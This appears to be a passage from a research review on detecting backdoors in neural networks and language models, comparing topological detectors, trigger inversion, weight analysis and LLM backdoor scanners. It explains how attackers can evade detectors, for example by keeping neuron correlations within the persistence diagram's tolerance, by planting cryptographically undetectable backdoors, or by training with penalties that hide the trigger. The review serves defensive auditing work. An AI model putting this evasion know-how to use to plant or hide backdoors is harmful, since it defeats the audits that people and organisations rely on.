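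| Attack | AUC, TED → TED++ | Triggered images caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive patch | 0.86 → 1.00 | 34 → 50 | 0 → 3 |
| Adaptive blend | 0.62 → 0.93 | 1 → 49 | 3 → 11 |
| Patch that affects one source class | 0.69 → 1.00 | 1 → 50 | 1 → 5 |
| Ordinary blended pattern | 0.99 → 0.92 | 50 → 41 | 3 → 8 |

TED++ fixed TED's worst failures, but often with more false alarms. For the adaptive blend, it flagged about a fifth of the clean images. It also did worse than TED on the ordinary blended pattern. Across all nine attacks, TED++ raised the average AUC from 0.830 to 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.907 to 0.958 on traffic signs.

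The small number of examples explains only part of TED's poor performance. With 20 examples per class, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.84 for the adaptive patch and 0.76 for the adaptive blend, while TED++ reached at least 0.99 on both.

Mo and colleagues found the patch that affects one source class easy to detect on CIFAR-10, but Le and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.74 for TED on this attack, even with 20 examples per class. The two papers share two authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Differences in the networks or their training may explain it. If so, TED's results on one network are a poor guide to its results on another.

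TED++ works better than TED when data is scarce. With two examples per class on CIFAR-10, its average AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.692 for TED. It can also work when some classes have no examples. If the predicted class has none, TED++ substitutes the most likely class that has some. When 40% of the classes were missing, its average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880. Both methods have to compare each input with the stored examples in every layer, which Le and colleagues acknowledge can require a lot of computation in very deep networks.

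None of the nine attacks targets TED++, and the adaptive patch and blend attacks are older than TED and TED++. The results therefore do not show how TED++ would perform against an attacker who trains a network to keep triggered inputs inside the tube.

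## What an attacker who knows the detector can do

An adaptive attacker knows which detector the auditor will use and builds the backdoor to avoid it. Zheng and colleagues report no test against such an attacker in their paper or its supplement. Their label-consistent trigger hides poisoned images from people who inspect the training data, but it is not designed to keep the persistence diagram normal. By contrast, Mo and colleagues trained networks to evade detection by TED's neighbour ranks.

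The topological detector's success on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence that it would catch backdoors designed to evade it. Theory gives some guidance by showing limits on what a persistence diagram can reveal and cases in which no efficient detector can work.

### Hiding within the diagram's tolerance

By the stability theorem, networks with similar correlations must have similar diagrams. If every correlation in a backdoored network is within 0.02 of the matching one in a clean network, then every birth and death is also within 0.02, except for those of some very short-lived loops. The largest persistence therefore differs by at most 0.04.

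Resistance to noise therefore also helps an attacker, because small deliberate changes to the correlations affect the diagram as little as small errors do. An auditor with 200 independent images would typically misjudge a correlation of 0.65 by about 0.04, which is twice the change in this example.

Whether 0.02 is close enough to escape detection depends on how much clean networks differ from one another. The results in *Be Persistent* imply that the average persistence of the five longest-lived loops has a standard deviation of about 0.025 among clean CIFAR-10 networks. The stability theorem limits changes in this average just as it limits changes in the largest persistence. If the values follow a bell curve, we can calculate the highest AUC that this one feature could reach:

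| Largest difference in any correlation | Largest change in persistence | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

A match to within 0.02 does not guarantee evasion, although the actual AUC could be much lower than the maximum. The detector's other features could also help the auditor, especially averages over all loops, which the theorem does not limit.

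A network with 1,496 neurons has about 1.1 million correlations between pairs of neurons, but the detector's classifier receives only 12 numbers. An attacker therefore has many ways to keep those numbers in the normal range without matching every correlation.

### Whether such a network can exist

The stability argument does not show that anyone can train a network with both near-normal correlations and a working backdoor. Whether this is possible depends partly on which inputs the auditor uses.

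If some inputs carry the trigger, the backdoor has to change the network's output on them, which makes it harder to keep the correlations normal. Suppose a tenth of the images are 9s, and half of these carry the trigger. An early neuron responds to every 9. In a clean network, the output neuron for "9" does the same, so the two have a correlation of 1. In the backdoored network, the output neuron responds only to the 9s without the trigger, and the correlation falls to 0.69. The attacker could restore it by changing the early neuron too, but that would alter the early neuron's correlations with other neurons.

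An auditor without the trigger cannot force the two networks' correlations to differ. On clean images, both networks should give the same answers, so their correlations need not differ. A backdoor made by editing dormant neurons can even leave all of these correlations unchanged.

The warping attack in *Be Persistent*, which plants its backdoor through training, barely raised loop persistence, even though it does not target a topological detector. Some of the correlations, or some of the 12 features, may still have differed noticeably from normal.

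An attacker may also be able to train directly against the diagram. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier work that used topological penalties during training for other purposes. The computation would be slow, since 10,000 diagrams would take more than three days at their program's average speed. That might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

### How different the backdoored task is

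The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues includes an analysis from a team at Indiana University Bloomington that ties detectability to "task distance", which compares what a normal network and a backdoored one have to learn. The normal task is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The backdoored task is a similar distribution in which inputs with the trigger are more common and have the attacker's label.

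Task distance is the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of input-label pairs. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with no pairs in common. If the distance is 0.2 and a single pair is equally likely to come from either task, someone who sees the pair can identify its source at most 60% of the time.

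The analysis assumes at first that the backdoor changes the output only on inputs with the trigger. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that carry the trigger in the backdoored task, and $b$ their share in the normal task. Let $\Delta$ measure how much the two tasks differ on these inputs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. In this notation, which is simpler than the original, the team's theorem states that when $a\ge b$, the distance $d$ satisfies

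$$a-b(1-\Delta)\;\le\; d\;\le\; a$$

For example, if a fifth of the images in the backdoored task carry a mark that never occurs in normal images, the distance is 0.2. If a tenth of normal images also carry the mark, and half of those already have the attacker's label, the distance falls to 0.15.

The lower limit is exact when the trigger always produces the attacker's label and inputs with the trigger otherwise have the same distribution in both tasks. It can be too high for less reliable backdoors. Suppose that $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$, and that inputs with the trigger have the attacker's label 75% of the time in the backdoored task but 25% of the time in the normal one. Then $\Delta=0.5$ and the formula gives a lower limit of 0.30, which is above the actual distance of 0.25.

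The team identifies four properties of a backdoor that affect the distance:

- **Tolerance:** If slightly altered versions of the trigger also work, more inputs activate the backdoor and the distance grows.
- **Choice of trigger:** The distance is larger for a pattern that rarely occurs in normal data.
- **Side effects:** Training can also change the network's answers on some inputs without the trigger, which increases the distance.
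- **Change in output:** The distance grows as the attacker's intended outputs move further from the normal ones.

Reducing the distance has drawbacks for the attacker. A trigger that must match exactly may fail if the image is compressed or photographed, and a pattern that is common in normal data may activate the backdoor by accident. If the distance reaches zero, the two tasks are the same and there is no backdoor.

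The analysis does not establish how well a topological detector would work, because task distance describes inputs and labels, not neurons. Two networks can perform the same task with different internal correlations, although similar tasks may tend to produce similar networks. The team did not test the theory on topological features.

The existing results do not clearly follow the theory either. An all-to-one trigger affects more inputs than a one-to-one trigger, so it should be easier to detect, all else being equal. Yet the topological detector did worse on the all-to-one TrojAI ResNets than on the one-to-one MNIST and CIFAR-10 ResNets, although the TrojAI triggers were also more varied.

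### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove a stronger result, that some backdoors cannot be detected with a realistic amount of computing power, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard.

The attacker trains a classifier for someone else and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. For example, a bank might outsource the training of a loan classifier. The attacker could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

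A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem has two forms, which differ in what the auditor can see.

**The black-box form** applies when an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check changes the classifier's output. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

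This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network. A topological detector inspects the network, so it might still detect the black-box form through correlations among the added neurons.

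**The white-box form** covers an auditor who has the full network, including its weights, and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of classifier with one hidden layer, called a random Fourier feature network:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the input's values, and the sign of the total gives the class. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random, leaves them fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$.

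The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, so the total does too and the classifier switches to the other class.

To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish the patterned weights from truly random ones. This is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Solving it efficiently would also make it possible to find unusually short vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points), which cryptographers believe is infeasible in high dimensions.

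The white-box form applies to topological detectors. A network with $m$ neurons has about $m^3/6$ triangles, and Zheng and colleagues note that the standard matrix reduction takes at most cubic time in the number of pieces. The total time so grows no faster than about $m^9$, which is slow but still efficient in the theorem's sense. If the lattice assumption holds, the detector's AUC on these networks can exceed 0.5 by only a negligible amount. Reference models do not help, because an efficient algorithm could generate its own clean and backdoored examples.

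The protection fails if the auditor obtains both a triggered input and its original, because the difference between them is the key, which also works on every other input.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

In November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. The white-box theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure.

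According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers who reviewed the results, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of the results strengthen the theoretical case for those systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic that its confidence in unstructured lattices had increased.

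The new attack is impractical even for structured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the backdoor theorem, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. The lattice assumption behind the white-box theorem therefore still stands, although nobody has proved it.

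The black-box form needs a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. Any secure digital signature scheme implies this, and CIRG still recommends moving to standards that include a lattice-based signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a white-box construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It assumes that finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random graph, is hard. The lattice results provide no evidence about that assumption.

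### Why ordinary trained networks are a different case

Unlike the image classifiers that Zheng and colleagues studied, the networks in the white-box theorem have only one hidden layer, so they cannot contain a shortcut between an early hidden layer and a late one. Their hidden weights also stay random, whereas training normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the white-box backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent.

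In the black-box setting, a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. An attacker can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. This change does not hide the backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights.

Most backdoors in detection experiments come from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably cannot make a backdoor undetectable in their strict sense. Their white-box attacker instead tampers with the random numbers used in training.

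*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. If the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the network has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn it by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

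Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept secret part of the rule that determined which inputs were triggers. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers.

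| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

This result is of limited use to an auditor, who usually has no labelled triggers. Kaneko also tested trigger inversion as a way to obtain them, using rules that required several strings to appear together. The defender could learn rules with up to eight strings from at most 10,000 examples, but most attempts with ten strings failed. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a backdoor, so it does not guarantee that a poisoned network has an abnormal persistence diagram.

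### Defences that do not require detection

Because some backdoors are undetectable, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to prevent or disable them without finding them. One is to make the trainer prove that the training followed an agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the trainer could still plant the white-box backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training alone, and it does not solve the problem when the customer relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

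Another defense is to average the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This prevents small changes to the input from having a large effect, even if the classifier has a backdoor. But the noise must be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

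## What topological detectors offer a model audit

A topological detector has demanding requirements, and its results are easy to misread when most models are clean.

### What the detector requires

To use the detector that Zheng and colleagues built, an auditor needs:

- the activations of individual neurons, which means having the model itself and not just access to it through an online service
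- a few clean inputs
- dozens of reference models with a similar architecture and task, each known to be clean or backdoored

Anyone who has downloaded a model can usually meet the first two requirements. The third is manageable for small image classifiers, which take little compute to train. Zheng and colleagues trained each version of their detector on about 100 such classifiers.

The third requirement is much harder to meet for a single large language model. Almost no auditor could train 100 such models from scratch. Reese and colleagues explain that even TrojAI, a government programme, fine-tuned existing models for all its large language model rounds, because training from scratch took too much computing power. A detector trained on fine-tuned models might miss a backdoor that entered during the original training. An auditor who makes reference models by fine-tuning copies of the suspect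 model has a worse problem, because every copy labelled "clean" may contain the backdoor the auditor is looking for.

The correlation graph would also be far too large. A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has 131,072 neurons, counting each activation as one. They form about 375 trillion triangles, more than 600,000 times as many as in the largest graphs from the image experiments.

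TrojAI gradually gave teams fewer reference models, partly to make the task more realistic. In some later rounds, teams received just one clean model and one backdoored one. Two examples are too few to train a classifier on 12 topological features.

Some auditors can use a trusted earlier version of the same model instead. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, consider an organisation that keeps updating its own model with data it cannot fully check. Their method, MIST, has three steps:

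1. Train and fine-tune the model several times on trusted data.
2. Summarise each layer's activity on clean inputs as a histogram, and measure how much the histograms normally change during fine-tuning.
3. Measure the change caused by the real update, and flag the new version if the change is abnormal.

Across four datasets and eight attacks, MIST had an average accuracy of 95% after one update, and 89% when the model had gone through several clean updates since the trusted version. MIST needs no backdoored examples, but it needs a clean predecessor and repeated training runs, so it does not help with a model from an unknown source. The same design could use persistence diagrams instead of histograms and measure change by the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams, though nobody seems to have tested this.

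### How often a flag would be right

The topological detector correctly classified 87% of ResNet18 networks on MNIST, where half the networks had backdoors. Suppose it catches 87% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 13% of clean ones, and an auditor uses it on 10,000 models, 1% of them backdoored.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,287 | 8,613 | 9,900 |
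| Total | 1,374 | 8,626 | 10,000 |

Only 87 of the 1,374 flagged models have backdoors, or about 6%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$\Pr(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.87\times 0.01}{0.87\times 0.01+0.13\times 0.99}\approx 0.063$$

The flag still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 6%, and having no flag lowers it to 0.15%.

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends heavily on how likely a backdoor was before the test. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, about one flag in 1,500 is correct. If the auditor already has strong reason to suspect a particular model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 50%, a flag raises it to 87%.

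A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. For half the flags to be right when 1% of models have backdoors, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of clean models while still catching 87% of backdoored ones. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 300 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%. The main experiments with the topological detector had only 12 to 14 clean networks in each test set.

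### What the auditor learns from a flag

The detector gives the auditor a score. The auditor can also extract the most persistent loop and see which neurons and layers it passes through. Neither reveals the trigger or the output the attacker wants, so the auditor cannot demonstrate the backdoor to the model's supplier or check whether a positive result is a false alarm.

The auditor could start with the loop by finding the inputs that most strongly activate its neurons and checking whether they share an odd feature. But the loop may have little to do with why the classifier flagged the network, because the classifier might flag a network whose components merge early even if its loops are normal.

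Zheng and colleagues suggest that their approach might also help remove the abnormal structure, but they do not test this. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that the repair removed by the share of normal accuracy that it preserved. For example, if a repair lowers the attack success rate from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Without the trigger, an auditor can measure only the second factor and so could not tell whether a repair had worked.

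### Trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues name trigger inversion and weight analysis as the two main strategies for finding backdoors in trained models. They write that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful in the competition.

Their report covers the topological detector in section 5.B.1.e, on signatures of backdoors in image classifiers. That section is in the chapter on trigger inversion, which is an odd place for a detector that does not reconstruct triggers. The section largely repeats the original paper's conclusion, including the claim that the detector is highly competitive, so it is not an independent assessment.

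Trigger inversion usually starts with clean images and an adjustable pattern. The search repeatedly calculates how each part of the pattern affects the network's output and adjusts the pattern to push the images towards another class. A small pattern that changes the prediction on many images is a likely trigger. Some versions first look for neurons that can switch the prediction, then search for an input that activates them. Others search among the network's internal features, which can help with triggers that change the whole image.

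In TrojAI's first round, the best trigger-inversion result was an AUC of 0.91. Zheng and colleagues tested the topological detector on two kinds of first-round network and got AUCs of 0.87 and 0.69. These figures do not establish which method is better, because TrojAI scored teams on withheld models and Zheng and colleagues used the public ones. Trigger-inversion results also depend on the version used, since Neural Cleanse did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

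Early versions were slow. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every target class. K-Arm, a later method, works on one class at a time and favours those where the search is making progress, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods. Scanning was even slower for networks that locate objects in an image, because the search also has to consider many possible boxes. In one such round, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a specialised method, took a few hundred seconds.

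Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It can also find patterns that fool a clean network, including the weaknesses that TrojAI calls natural Trojans. One remedy, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural. Attackers can also make the trigger harder to find by changing how the network's output varies around triggered inputs, as a TrojAI team did with an attack called GRASP.

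A successful trigger search gives the auditor a pattern to test on new images, which the topological detector does not. If the pattern reliably produces the same wrong answer, the model has a demonstrable weakness, whether or not someone planted it.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters and needs no inputs. Most versions calculate statistics from the weights, such as averages, norms and singular values, and train a classifier on reference models. Once trained, the classifier can check a model very quickly.

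One TrojAI method applies a linear classifier directly to the weights instead of to summary statistics. If the models share a starting model, the method first subtracts that model's weights. It then selects the 1,000 weights that best separate the clean reference models from the backdoored ones. The table compares its AUC with the best trigger-inversion result in three rounds.

| Round and task | Linear weight classifier | Trigger inversion |
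|---|---|---|
| 10, locating objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, locating objects | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Round 10 used two architectures and one dataset, while Round 13 used more varied architectures and datasets. The weight classifier's collapse in Round 13 suggests that a detector can fail when the reference models it learns from differ from one another. The topological detector could have the same weakness.

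Another difficulty is that the order of neurons is arbitrary in networks that start from different random weights. The TrojAI researchers therefore sorted the weights within each layer's table. For ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00. For ResNets in Round 11, which started from the same pretrained weights, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 because it removed useful information about position.

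Persistence diagrams do not depend on this order either, but sorting takes much less computation. On another set of small image classifiers, the sorted-weight method had an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 reference models. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same networks.

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights can be too small to detect. Like the topological detector, the classifier gives a score but doesn't identify the trigger, and attackers can alter the weights to evade the classifier.

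### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because there are so many possible phrases. BAIT, a method from the TrojAI programme, searches for the attacker's intended output instead. Suppose a backdoored model has learned to answer "Click here for more information" whenever the trigger appears. Training on that sentence creates strong links between its words. If the auditor adds "Click" after an ordinary question, the model may continue with the rest of the sentence even without the trigger.

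BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the possible first token of the attacker's output. It appends the token to several ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and averages their probabilities over the prompts. A continuation with an unusually high average is a likely target, and BAIT flags the model if that average exceeds 0.9.

In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. In TrojAI's Round 19, its AUC was 1.00. The tests included three proprietary models that the developers could reach only through an online service, where they could not have used a topological detector. BAIT reveals the target but not the trigger, and it assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed piece of text.

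In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that looks for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it around the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no reference models, and works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it generate text with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
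2. Find strings that recur in the generated text and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate before some ordinary prompts and measure its effect on the model. Keep the ten highest-ranked candidates.
4. Flag the model if any of these candidates changes its answers enough.

The third step combines three signals. When a real trigger is present, the prompt's tokens attend only weakly to it, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another. The output also becomes more predictable and differs from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

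The scanner's tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In a harder test, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six models.

The researchers also ran BAIT on some of the models from the main test:

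| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by Microsoft's scanner | Detected by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT did worse here than its developers had reported, although the comparison may not be exact. Its percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, but the stated numbers for the two families are 6 and 12.

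The scanner's detection rate is almost the same as the 87% in the base-rate example. Its false-positive rate is uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. But a false alarm matters less when the auditor has a candidate trigger, because the auditor can add it to new prompts and see whether the model misbehaves.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and offers no formal guarantee. An attacker could also make partial triggers less useful by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. The last step is less general than the others because the researchers used a different measure in each test, similarity between answers in one and security flaws in the other. An auditor looking for another kind of misbehaviour might need a new measure.

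Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the output is fixed, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and has not been tried on models that handle images or sound. It recommends the scanner as part of a broader defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

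*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that finds triggers without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights of a fine-tuned model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method needs no reference models, but an attacker could evade it. In eight models trained with a penalty to hide the trigger, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

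### Where a topological score could help

A topological score might be useful as a first screen before trigger inversion, which is slower. In the base-rate example, the auditor would run trigger inversion on 1,374 models instead of 10,000 but would miss the 13 backdoored models that the screen did not flag. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage process with weight analysis as the screen. Weight analysis is faster and needs no inputs, so the topological detector would have to catch more backdoors, or different ones, to be worth using instead.

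A persistent loop could also guide trigger inversion. Some versions begin by looking for suspicious neurons, and they could try the neurons in the loop first. If the search then found an input pattern that activated those neurons and changed the prediction, the auditor would have a trigger to test.

For language models, topology might help rank the scanner's candidates. Fay and colleagues' comparison of prompt clouds requires triggered prompts, which an auditor normally lacks but the scanner could supply. The auditor would also need to test harmless phrases of the same length as a control.

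No published study seems to have measured how much a score based on neuron correlations adds to any of these tools. The closest result is for TopoTrigger, the trigger-inversion method that favours compact triggers. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's topological constraint raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.92 on TrojAI's fourth round and reduced the search from about 50 steps to 30. That constraint applies to the trigger's shape, not to the neurons' activity.

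The gain from combining two detectors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the auditor applies a second detector, with the same error rates, to the 1,374 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will flag about 76 backdoored models and 167 clean ones, so 31% of the models flagged twice will have backdoors. If it makes exactly the same errors, that share will stay at 6%. Real detectors probably fall in between, since about 7% of TrojAI's clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. To find out where a topological score falls, researchers would need to run it and a trigger-inversion method on the same unseen models and check whether the two together rank those models better than trigger inversion alone.
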